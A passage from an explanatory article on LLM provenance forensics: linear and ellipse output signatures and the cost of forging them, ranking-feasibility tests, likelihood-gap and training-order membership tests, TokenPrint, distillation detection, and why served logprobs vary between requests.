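The term *Wh* lies in the owner's subspace, and the other term is a mixture of the columns of *A*. A LoRA update of rank 16 gives *A* 16 columns, so the suspect's outputs together can add at most 16 dimensions to the owner's subspace. An independently trained model with a hidden size of 2,048 would add about 2,048.

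Yang and Wu tried both checks on Google's Gemma, which has that hidden size and a vocabulary of 256,000. They fine-tuned it with LoRA at ranks of 16, 32 and 64, on either the attention layers or the last layer, using two datasets. They also tested a newer model with the same structure, which they call Gemma-2.

| Suspect | Average distance from Gemma's subspace | Dimensions added by 300 outputs |
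|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA on attention | 0.00007–0.00011 | 1 |
| Gemma with LoRA on the last layer | 670,000–760,000 | 11–22 |
| "Gemma-2" | 550,000 | 300 |

The single added dimension for Gemma itself comes from the unknown constant in the probabilities. The models with a modified last layer lie further from Gemma than "Gemma-2" does, so distance alone would mislead an investigator, but counting dimensions clearly separates these models from "Gemma-2". The count also stayed at 22 or below when the LoRA rank was 64, which Yang and Wu take as a sign that fine-tuning makes changes of even lower rank than LoRA permits. Anyone repeating the work should follow their written definition, because the published pseudocode counts every output outside the owner's subspace, which for a modified last layer would normally be all 300.

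The 3,000 outputs from "Gemma-2" added 2,052 dimensions, about as many as an unrelated model's would. Yang and Wu conclude that the model had been either extensively fine-tuned or trained from scratch, and they count the result as evidence that the fingerprint is unique. If it was fine-tuned, however, the method missed a derivative. Ordinary full fine-tuning can alter every column of *W*, and nothing then limits the number of new dimensions. The experiment included no known fully fine-tuned descendant and only one model that might have been unrelated. It therefore supports the method for LoRA and similar low-rank changes, and for fine-tuning that leaves the last layer unchanged.

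### From a subspace to an ellipse

The linear signature is easy to copy, because anyone who collects *d* independent outputs knows the subspace and can adjust an invented output to lie in it. In the three-token example, a forger could replace the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.635, 0.259 and 0.106, which leave no residual beyond rounding. A match is therefore weak evidence that an output came from the model when the person supplying it has a motive to pass it off as the model's.

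A stricter constraint comes from the normalisation step just before the last layer. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers *x* by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / √(ε + mean of *x*ᵢ²)

If we ignore the constant ε, which only prevents division by zero, the result always has length √*d*. Dividing it by √*d* gives a length of 1, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Normalisation keeps the direction of *x* and discards its length, so every result lies on a sphere. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, in some designs adds another, and applies *W*. These steps stretch, rotate and shift the sphere into an ellipse, strictly a hyperellipsoid with thousands of axes.

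Consider a model with a two-number hidden state and an unembedding matrix with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits (1.2, 0.8, −2.0). An investigator can check an output by recovering its hidden state, which consists of half the first logit and the second logit, and must be a vector of length 1. The logits (1, 1, −2) give (0.5, 1), whose length is about 1.118, so they are off the ellipse and did not come from this model. The linear test would have accepted them, because any three centred logits sum to zero and so have only two free dimensions, which this model's two columns span.

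Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, along with the Olmo 2 checkpoint mentioned earlier. Because the models have different vocabularies, they first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, keeping the probabilities of shared tokens as close as possible. This in effect forged the linear signature, so only the ellipse could distinguish the models. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that had generated it, by several orders of magnitude.

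The investigator needs the last layer's parameters and one full output, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. A constant temperature setting interferes little with the test because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would give every output a length of 0.5 instead of 1, and an investigator who saw several outputs would recognise the pattern. Truncation interferes more, because if the API returns values for fewer than *d* tokens, genuine outputs fall somewhere inside the ellipse's projection onto those tokens, much as a hollow ball casts a solid shadow. An output outside the projection still rules the model out, but one inside it is only weak evidence that the model produced it.

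### What it costs to copy an ellipse

An ellipse in two dimensions needs five points to pin it down. In *d* dimensions the number is *d*(*d* + 3)/2, because the equation has that many unknown coefficients. For a hidden size of 4,096, this comes to 8,394,752 outputs, whereas 4,096 are enough for the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of collecting them from OpenAI's charges in September 2025:

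| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | up to 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70B-scale model at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The price rises with roughly the cube of the hidden size. The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo is based on the upper estimate of its hidden size, and would fall to about $100,000 if the hidden size were 4,096. A large company or a government could afford any of these sums.

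Fitting the ellipse to the data is a bigger obstacle. With the best known methods, fitting time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They also timed fits of up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. By extrapolation, a typical 70B model would take thousands of years. Even babbage-002 is six times as wide as the largest ellipse they timed, so its fit would take about 47,000 times as long, and someone who spent the $1,056 on data still couldn't practically compute the ellipse. The researchers warn that such extrapolations are rough, and nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than "unforgeable".

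One proposal is to use a model's ellipse like the secret key in a message authentication code, which the sender and verifier share. The law might require providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the deposited ellipse. As with any shared key, anyone who can verify an output can also forge one. The scheme doesn't protect open-weight models, because their ellipses are public.

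The check also tests each token's output separately, so someone could save genuine outputs from different conversations and arrange them to make their top tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defences. The provider could keep a database of everything its model has produced, which would be expensive, or the verifier could use a model trained to reconstruct prompts from logprobs to check whether the later outputs fit the earlier text.

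### Rankings without values

Few APIs now return enough logprobs for either of these tests. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a ranking of the tokens would be enough. A ranking is feasible for a model if some hidden state *h* produces logits *Wh* in that order.

The one-number model with *W* = (2, 1, 0) can produce only two of the six possible rankings of its tokens. A positive *h* gives Paris, Lyon, Nice, and a negative *h* gives the reverse. The ranking Lyon, Paris, Nice is impossible because Lyon ranks above Paris only if *h* is negative, and Paris ranks above Nice only if *h* is positive. But rankings discard information, so the model can produce the order of the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 even though the probabilities themselves failed the linear test.

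In a model of realistic size, the lost information hardly matters because infeasible rankings vastly outnumber feasible ones. A typical matrix with seven tokens and three columns allows 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings, or 7%. With 32,000 tokens and 400 columns, about 10²⁶⁰⁸ of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ rankings are feasible. A ranking from one model therefore has practically no chance of being feasible for an unrelated model, if their matrices behave like random ones in this respect. Trained matrices are not random, so the researchers also tested the claim on real models.

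An investigator can check a ranking of the top *k* tokens by writing it as a list of inequalities. Each token's logit must be higher than the next one's, and the *k*th token's logit must be higher than that of every token outside the list. These conditions are linear in the hidden state *h*, so linear programming can either find an *h* that satisfies them or establish that none exists. If the ranking of the top 500 tokens is infeasible, so is the ranking of the top 501. The investigator can therefore use binary search to find the smallest infeasible *k*, called the feasibility boundary.

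The earlier example of Pythia 70M, in which one training step made all 100 full rankings infeasible, comes from this experiment. The boundaries show how much of each ranking remained feasible. They fell below 100 for an untrained matrix and came closer to 512, the model's hidden size, for trained relatives. Among these, the model's own final checkpoint had higher boundaries than a model trained from scratch on slightly different data. Only the copy one training step away had boundaries above 512. The boundary therefore gives a rough measure of similarity as well as a yes-or-no answer. It could conceivably help with lineage, but the researchers did not test it on a range of derivatives and unrelated models. Differences in hidden size also complicate this use, since the wider Pythia 160M had higher boundaries than its similarity to Pythia 70M would justify.

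The researchers also tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against Olmo 3 8B Instruct, which the same developers made by further training. The Instruct model could have put the top 2,480 tokens in exactly that order, but the 2,481st ruled it out. Each check took two to three minutes and the whole search about half an hour. The boundary may differ for other rankings, but this one gives an idea of how long a list has to be to separate a large model from a close relative. The test is useless for very short lists because almost any token can come first in almost any model.

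### Why a ranking signature is hard to forge

An attacker would have to construct a matrix that allows the same rankings as the hidden one to forge this signature. Finlayson and colleagues prove that this is computationally hard by relating it to an old problem in geometry.

If a model's hidden state has only two numbers, each token's row in *W* is a point in a plane, and the hidden state is a direction in that plane. The ranking orders the tokens by how far their points lie in that direction. As the direction turns through half a circle, tokens next to each other in the ranking swap places one pair at a time, and every pair swaps exactly once. For example, three tokens might go through the rankings 123, 132, 312 and 321.

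Sequences that obey this swapping rule are easy to write down, but some do not correspond to any arrangement of points. The smallest such case has only five tokens. Earlier mathematicians had proved that deciding whether an arrangement exists is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. Problems in this class ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and the complete ones are at least as hard as any problem in NP. An attacker with a fast method for finding a matrix to fit any set of rankings could also solve the geometric problem, by running the method on the sequence and checking whether it finds a matrix. Forgery is therefore at least as hard as the geometric problem.

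The proof concerns only the worst case. Some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy for most examples in practice, and nobody knows how hard this one is on average. Finlayson and colleagues say that the signature is not known to be cryptographically secure. They attacked a small random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns by training a second matrix to reproduce its rankings. The training usually failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts, but the fitted matrices could not produce any of 2,000 new rankings.

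Full rankings do leak an approximation of *W*, but it is too coarse to pass as the original. Tokens that tend to rise and fall together in the rankings have correlated logits, and with enough rankings an attacker can estimate the subspace from these correlations. The best estimate for Pythia 70M had feasibility boundaries of only 360 to 390, so it was further from the true matrix than the model's last two checkpoints are from each other. A provider can limit the leak by publishing only the top *k* tokens. For Pythia 70M, any *k* between about 370 and 16,000 would display the signature while revealing less than an attacker could learn by downloading a sibling model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest setting *k* equal to the hidden size, which would still mean thousands of tokens for a large model.

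### Forging parameters and forging outputs

The proof covers forging parameters, which means constructing a last layer that imposes the same constraints as the original. A forger who only wants to attribute a false answer to a model needs just one output that passes the check. Anyone with the right parameters can generate such outputs, but there may be other ways to get them.

The 2025 paper on ellipses defines forgery as producing a false output, but its evidence is about how hard it is to recover the ellipse. In the later paper, Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that forging outputs remains an open question for both signatures.

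The geometry allows at least one trivial forgery. In a model that adds no constants in its last layers, reversing the sign of the hidden state reverses the sign of every logit. The new hidden state is still on the sphere, so the new logits are still on the ellipse. In the two-number example, a forger who saw the genuine logits (1.2, 0.8, −2.0) could submit (−1.2, −0.8, 2.0) without knowing anything about *W*. Reversing a feasible ranking also gives another feasible ranking. These forgeries turn the model's least likely token into its first choice, so any verifier who looked at them would be suspicious. But they pass the mathematical check, and no theorem rules out more plausible ones. In a dispute over who wrote a particular answer, a match is therefore strong evidence that the logits are genuine if the suspected forger is careless, but somewhat weaker evidence if the forger is good at mathematics.

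### Precision and its price

Because these signatures are so precise, a mismatch does not rule out that a suspect model was derived from the original. Finlayson and colleagues call the linear test one-sided because light fine-tuning is enough to make a derivative fail it. The result depends on whether the change reaches the last layer. Gemma passed Yang and Wu's first check after LoRA had altered its attention layers at rank 64, but a single step of ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights slightly, destroyed Pythia's ranking signature. Finlayson and colleagues expect quantisation to leave the ellipse intact because providers generally do not quantise the last layer. Pythia did lose its ranking signature at lower precision, but this is compatible with their expectation if the reduction extended to the unembedding matrix.

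This precision helps when checking a file of supposedly leaked weights, and so does resistance to forgery. Suppose the private model's API returned full logprobs and an investigator used only the linear signature. A hoaxer could have collected outputs from the API, calculated the subspace and built a file whose unembedding matrix spans it. The file would pass even though the hoaxer had never seen the real weights. A hoaxer working from rankings could at best fit a matrix to the rankings already collected. An investigator who requested fresh rankings would expose it, just as the 2,000 new rankings exposed the fitted matrices in the experiment.

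The investigator could instead run the file on a prompt and compare its answer with the API's. That requires a complete, working copy of the model and the exact input, including any system prompt the provider adds in secret. Checking the signature requires neither, but it provides evidence only about the last layer. Someone with access to the true unembedding matrix could have filled the rest of the file with anything.

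The method would have struggled with the Miqu leak. Before Arthur Mensch confirmed the files' origin, users had only clues, such as a prompt format that matched Mistral's and a name that could stand for "Mistral quantized". According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he described the files as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. An outsider would have needed full logits or long rankings from the original model, which Mistral had supplied to early customers. Even with those, an exact check would have missed the leak if quantisation had changed the copy's last layer.

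## Log-probabilities as evidence of descent or distillation

Tests on full logits and rankings need hundreds or thousands of values for each token, and a derived model can fail them after a little further training. A looser comparison that tolerates such changes needs only one logprob per token. Over many tokens, it can show that two models assign unusually similar probabilities to the same text, but it can't tie a text to one exact set of weights.

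An investigator can collect text from the suspect model and compute the text's probability under the reference model and under other models. This method requires only text from the suspect. Alternatively, the investigator can choose a text and compute its probability under the suspect, but the suspect must then return logprobs for words it did not generate.

### The sequence-likelihood gap

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the tokens' logprobs. Dividing by the number of tokens makes long and short texts comparable. For a model *m* and a text *y* of *n* tokens, written in response to a prompt *x*, the average is

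*S*ₘ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ₘ(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

A sequence-likelihood gap is the difference between two models' averages on the same text. Suppose a suspect writes "The train left at noon", and each word is one token. These logprobs are invented:

| Token | Suspect | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| train | −1.2 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| left | −0.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
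| at | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| noon | −1.7 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Average | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The suspect's average gap per token is 0.1 with model A and 0.6 with model B. Model A gives the sentence about 61% of the probability that the suspect does, and model B about 5%. Model A is more likely to be related to the suspect, but one unusual word could reverse a result based on five tokens. Even over thousands of tokens, a small gap can have an innocent cause, such as similar training data. Per-token averages are also hard to compare when models split text into tokens differently.

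### Screening a model behind an API

Kim and Lee (2026), in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested how much an auditor could learn from ordinary API replies without choosing the prompts or planting a fingerprint. On 182 model variants from six families, a sequence-likelihood gap distinguished a known model's descendants from difficult controls in the same family with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00. The result is more convincing because of these controls, since models in one family often share a tokeniser, an architecture and much of their training data. But at an AUC of 0.85, there is a 15% chance that a randomly chosen control looks more like a descendant than a randomly chosen descendant does.

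An auditor could not use the gap to identify which derivative an API was serving or to reconstruct a lineage tree. The signal also failed when the provider added an adversarial system prompt (hidden instructions that change how the model replies). It disappeared without logprobs, although comparing the text itself still worked if the auditor knew the prompts. Of the disclosures Kim and Lee tested, one logprob per token was the least demanding that allowed this kind of screening. They recommend using the result to decide which models to investigate further, not as proof.

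An investigator who knows what the models were fine-tuned on, and can get logprobs for chosen text, can recover some of their lineage tree. TRACE, the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, works because fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples and descendants keep much of the increase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, which raises the average logprob of the mathematics examples by 0.4, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, which raises the average for the translation examples by 0.5. The final model gives higher logprobs than its parent only on the translation examples, but higher than the base model on both sets.

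TRACE scores each candidate parent by taking the largest gain and subtracting the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is greater. In this invented example, the true parent scores 0.5 and the base model 0.1. If the investigator mistakes the child for the parent, the score is −0.5, because the supposed descendant is worse at translation than its supposed parent. TRACE then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

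On 25 small trees, TRACE identified the right parent for 74% of models when it scored the actual training examples, and for 56% when it scored similar examples that the developers had not used in training. A method that compared only the models' top predictions was right for 62% and 51%, and guessing would be right for about 16%. The experiment also gave TRACE the base model, a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks and every model in the tree, which few real investigators would have. An investigator with the weights would do better, since distances between weights identified every parent–child pair in these trees, though not which model was the parent.

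### Traces of the training order

Shared training data is the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. Its test therefore uses the order of the training examples, which two training runs are very unlikely to share even if their data are identical.

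A finished language model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training, because later examples partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones. The effect resembles a palimpsest, a parchment that someone has erased and written over, leaving traces of the older text. Testing whether a model trained on a particular text is called membership inference.

The developer of the reference model takes a random sample of its training examples and notes when each one came up in training. It then obtains the suspect's logprobs for each example and calculates the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the ranking by probability agrees with the ranking by position in training. The test requires that the developer shuffled its training data randomly. If the suspect has no connection to the training run, every order of the examples is then equally likely, as with Zhu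 and colleagues' shuffled hidden units, so a standard formula gives an exact p-value.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.02 would give a p-value of about 0.26 with 1,000 examples, but about 10⁻¹⁰ with 100,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced the number of queries about tenfold by subtracting the log-probabilities of an independent model, which removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts.

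They tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and 12 of OLMo, two open model families with known training orders. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but four of the Pythia derivatives, which were all of the smallest size tested (1.4 billion parameters). Three of those four had become much worse at predicting the original training data, so the changes that hid their ancestry had also damaged them. Every OLMo derivative had a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The test also showed that one Pythia model was apparently mislabelled. Its developers had described it as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but it matched the order of the full dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

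The paper is inconsistent about how much text these tests used. Its main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. Its appendix gives 100,000 sequences for Pythia and 1 million or 5 million for OLMo. At 64 tokens per sequence, that is 6.4 million tokens for Pythia and 64 million or 320 million for OLMo. The appendix's figures fit the results better, because even with a correlation of 0.1, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴², like the one for Pythia 6.9B, would require more than 60,000 sequences.

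If the suspect returns only text, the developer can estimate the probabilities from its replies, and even a rough estimate from a single query gave low p-values. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, an essay about the method, calls it lightweight, which is true in that the developer needs no secret data and no change to its training. However, Kuditipudi and colleagues describe their own tests as somewhat costly.

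### When the investigator has only the suspect's text

Sometimes the investigator cannot query the suspect model and has only text that it may have generated, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two tests for this case. The one that needs less computation searches the text for runs of eight tokens that also occur in the training data, and checks whether more of the matches come from late in training. For an unmodified Pythia 6.9B checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. A few posts would therefore be too little text for the test, but it might help estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from one model.

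The other test needs far less text but more computing. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from near the end of training and repeats the last stretch several times, with the data in a new random order each time. If the original model wrote the text, it should give the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. The test measures the difference in standard deviations:

*z* = (original model's score − average score of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' scores

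On models with 3 million parameters, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. The test on OLMo 2 7B used three existing checkpoints that had trained on the same final data in different orders. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06, partly because there were only two copies to compare with. These p-values are approximate, unlike those from the query test. Fine-tuning also weakened the signal, which faded in the small models once the suspect had trained on new documents amounting to 1% of the original training run, even when the test used 32,000 tokens.

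Both tests require the training order, which few companies publish. A company can run the tests privately, but outsiders cannot check the result without the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the order, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. A court would also need to know that the order was genuine, because a dishonest accuser could sort its examples by the suspect's logprobs and claim that it trained on them in that order. Publishing a cryptographic digest of the order at the time of training would guard against this.

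### TokenPrint

A test can also use which tokens a model ranks as most likely, without their exact probabilities. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives every model the same 250 unfinished prompts on subjects including geography, science, code, mathematics and Chinese culture. Two examples are "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and the first lines of a computer program. For each prompt, TokenPrint takes the model's 20 most likely next tokens and converts them to text to compare models with different vocabularies.

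TokenPrint then measures the Jaccard overlap of the two models' lists, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one model's top three are "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" and another's are "Paris", "the" and "a", the lists share two of four distinct tokens, and the overlap is 0.5. TokenPrint averages this overlap over all prompts. Some tokens, such as "the", are likely after almost any prompt, so it also compares one model's lists with the other's lists for different prompts and subtracts that background overlap.

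Wu, Zhao and Chen applied TokenPrint to 32 open-weight models with known relationships:

| Relationship | Average overlap | After subtracting the background |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage group, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

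The top two rows rest on only three pairs each, but they show a serious problem for theft cases. Models that shared data but no weights overlapped with each other at least as much as real derivatives did with their bases. The effect persisted across companies, tokenisers and even architectures. A high score therefore suggests a similar training history but does not show that either developer took anything from the other.

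These figures come from a hidden state near the end of each model, and reading it requires the weights. The models' outputs were slightly better for telling models in the same lineage group from others, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.86 for the hidden state. Using only the top five output tokens still gave 0.87. TokenPrint could therefore work through an API that returns short lists of likely tokens and lets the auditor submit the prompts unaltered.

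The researchers also tested whether TokenPrint could identify the base models of five students that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model, R1, starting from published Qwen and Llama models. Among 33 candidates, TokenPrint ranked the correct base first for one student and second for the other four. The model ranked above the correct base was its instruction-tuned version for two students, another R1 student with a different base for the third, and a model from the next Qwen generation for the smallest. The base that TokenPrint ranked first was a mathematics version of Qwen, which an investigator going by size and tokeniser would have missed.

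TokenPrint narrows the search to a few relatives but cannot reliably pick the parent. It always ranks some candidate first, even if the real parent is not among the candidates. When Wu, Zhao and Chen removed the base models and their closest relatives from the list, the leading candidate's score was less than 1% above the runner-up's in four of the five cases. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the parent is not on the list.

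Finding a student's base model does not identify its teacher, so the researchers tested for the teacher separately by comparing 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's API did not provide logprobs, so they sampled the first token of its reply 24 times for each prompt and checked how often the most common one matched each model's top token. The four R1 students agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 77% to 85% of prompts, but two Qwen3 models agreed on 86%, and InternLM, another Chinese model, on 85%. As a group, the students did not differ significantly from the other models (p = 0.13).

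Comparing one student with its base model was more promising. The student built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B itself agreed on 69%. A single pair is weak evidence, but it suggests measuring how much more often a student agrees with the teacher than its base model does.

### Why a student can look unrelated to its teacher

Distillation raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's text, and many different sets of weights can do that. The student also has its own unembedding matrix, so it need not share the teacher's output geometry, and its linear signature would ordinarily identify the student rather than the teacher.

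TensorGuard's failure on distilled students was typical. Huang and colleagues also ran three tests based on weights or activations on the same 64 students and got AUCs between 0.494 and 0.514. None of the four tests identified any of the students at a false positive rate of 1%.

Their own test, DistillTrace, has the suspected teacher score the suspect's replies. It converts the probability *p* that the teacher gives each token into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and averages these over the reply. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes about 2.2. Four uninvolved models answer the same prompt, and DistillTrace subtracts the average score of their replies. It repeats this for 200 prompts and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data, to check whether the differences are mostly positive.

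DistillTrace did far better than the white-box tests, with an AUC of 0.851, but it detected only 33% of students at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the error rate an accuser would want. Changes to the system prompt or the sampling settings cut detection to 10–12%. The investigator also needs prompts that resemble the task the student learned. However, 200 queries to the suspect would cost less than a dollar. The test needs only text from the suspect, and a company that suspects someone of distilling its model can compute the teacher's probabilities itself.

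### Measuring the change from an earlier checkpoint

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect answers from several possible teachers. For each teacher, they measure the sequence-likelihood gap, which is how much more probable that teacher's answers are under the suspect model than under an earlier checkpoint of it.

In an invented example, the suspect gives teacher A's answers an average logprob of −0.8 and teacher B's −0.6, while the earlier checkpoint gave A's −1.3 and B's −0.7. A is the better candidate for the suspect's teacher, because the logprob of its answers rose by 0.5 and that of B's by only 0.1. B's answers have the higher logprob in the suspect because they were already easier to predict at the earlier checkpoint.

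The researchers distilled 19 students from three teachers and tested each student against four candidate teachers, using prompts that differed from the training prompts. The change in likelihood identified the right teacher every time. Raw likelihood identified it for 29% of the students of Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the other students. In one small model, the signal appeared after 32 training examples. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real-world models tested, which were six of DeepSeek's own R1 students and s1.1-32B.

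These perfect results assume that the true teacher is on the list. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder, because the investigator must set a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate has to be. With a threshold set on other students of the same teachers, the method detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false accusations. It found all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3 70B. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, then removed that teacher from the candidates, the method falsely accused another model in five of 19 cases. A threshold that was 85% accurate on the researchers' own students was only 54% accurate on the real-world ones.

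The method also depends heavily on the teacher's written-out reasoning. When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, the method identified the teacher for none of the seven models. If a closed model shows customers only an answer or a summary of its reasoning, an outsider can't collect the full reasoning to run the test. The owner can, but a student that never saw the reasoning may have learned little that the test could detect. The students of Llama 3.3 70B may be closer to that situation because they learned from answers without separate reasoning, and the method usually failed to detect them.

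Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose training is not fully public. Between its preview and its later release, Alibaba's QwQ-32B moved further towards R1 than towards any other candidate, and R1 came out during that time. This result is suggestive, but the others are weaker. For R1, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, it ranked R1 and the QwQ preview highest, but the earlier checkpoint was GPT-2 XL, a much older model with a different design. The researchers call these results preliminary because the models may all have learned from one another. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation, so an independent replication would be valuable.

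There is another clue for o1, which uses an unusual number of special characters. Known students of o1 gave its text a higher probability with those characters intact than with plain codes in their place. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 after allowing for the earlier checkpoint, while the largest gap among models not expected to have learned from o1 was 0.037. R1's gap was 0.937, more than twelve times that of any known student, but this may reflect the old model used for comparison more than distillation.

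### Finding the questions a student trained on

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, test whether a question was in a student model's distillation data. They found that students choose near-certain tokens more often when they answer questions from their training. To score a reply, they take its first 300 tokens and select those whose probability falls below a high threshold. They then raise each shortfall to a fixed power, which adjusts how much weight small shortfalls receive, and average the results. A low score suggests that the student has seen the question.

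The test had an AUC of 0.918 on a version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on about 800 of the 1,000 questions in a public dataset, and it found 47% of the training questions at a false positive rate of 1%. It needs one logprob for each token the student generates, but it doesn't need the teacher's answers. It cannot identify the teacher, because the student's logprobs would probably be much the same if another model had answered the same questions.

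A developer can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text, or adding a statistical pattern to the choice of words. A student trained on that text may learn the pattern too. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96% to 100% of students at p ≤ 0.05, for each of four teachers. In an experiment with 24 student architectures and a stricter limit of p ≤ 0.001, its method detected 45%, while an existing method detected 1.3%. The developer must add the watermark before anyone collects the text.

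### What laboratories have cited

The laboratories have based their own accusations mainly on account and traffic records, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 statement. Rawat and colleagues describe the major AI providers' detection methods similarly and note that they require usage logs, which outsiders don't have. Google also cited prompt counts, reporting more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone Gemini. Such records don't establish whether a particular model learned from the answers, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

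A laboratory could combine its records with a likelihood test. Anthropic knows which replies went to the accounts it suspects, and anyone can download Kimi K3 and its predecessor, Kimi K2. Anthropic could measure how much more probable those replies are under K3 than under K2, then do the same for similar replies that went only to other customers. A larger gain for the suspected accounts' replies would be hard to explain by general ability or shared public data. This comparison might be more sensitive than one based on new prompts, since TRACE found the right parent much more often with actual training examples than with similar ones. The test would work best if Moonshot had trained on the replies late and largely unchanged. Nobody yet knows which of the two models it would identify as the teacher if another model had rewritten the replies first.

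## Log-probabilities as evidence that a served model was changed or swapped

API customers usually want to know whether an endpoint (one model as served by one provider) still runs the same model as last month, or whether it runs the model the provider advertises. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) distinguishes detecting a change at an endpoint from verifying who owns a model. A test for endpoint changes should detect even small ones that a lineage test is meant to tolerate, such as weight compression.

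To detect a change, a customer can compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, which doesn't require the model's weights. This comparison can't show that the endpoint served the claimed model to begin with. To check that, the customer needs a trusted reference, such as a local copy of an open-weight model.

### Why identical requests return different logprobs

Logprobs for the same prompt often differ between requests even when nobody has changed the model, so the simplest check, sending a prompt twice and seeing whether the logprobs are equal, is unreliable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. Random token sampling does not explain this, because the software computes the logprobs before it chooses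 a token.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the software groups its additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics card repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer every time. Results vary mainly because the load on the server changes, and the batch size with it, according to a passage from the article quoted by Willison (2025). A customer's logprobs therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using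 the service.

Results in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, are also highly sensitive to the batch size, the type of graphics card and how the provider splits the model across cards, according to *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). Providers could remove much of this variation by using software that gives repeatable results, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that such software was about 34% slower on average.

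### Log Probability Tracking

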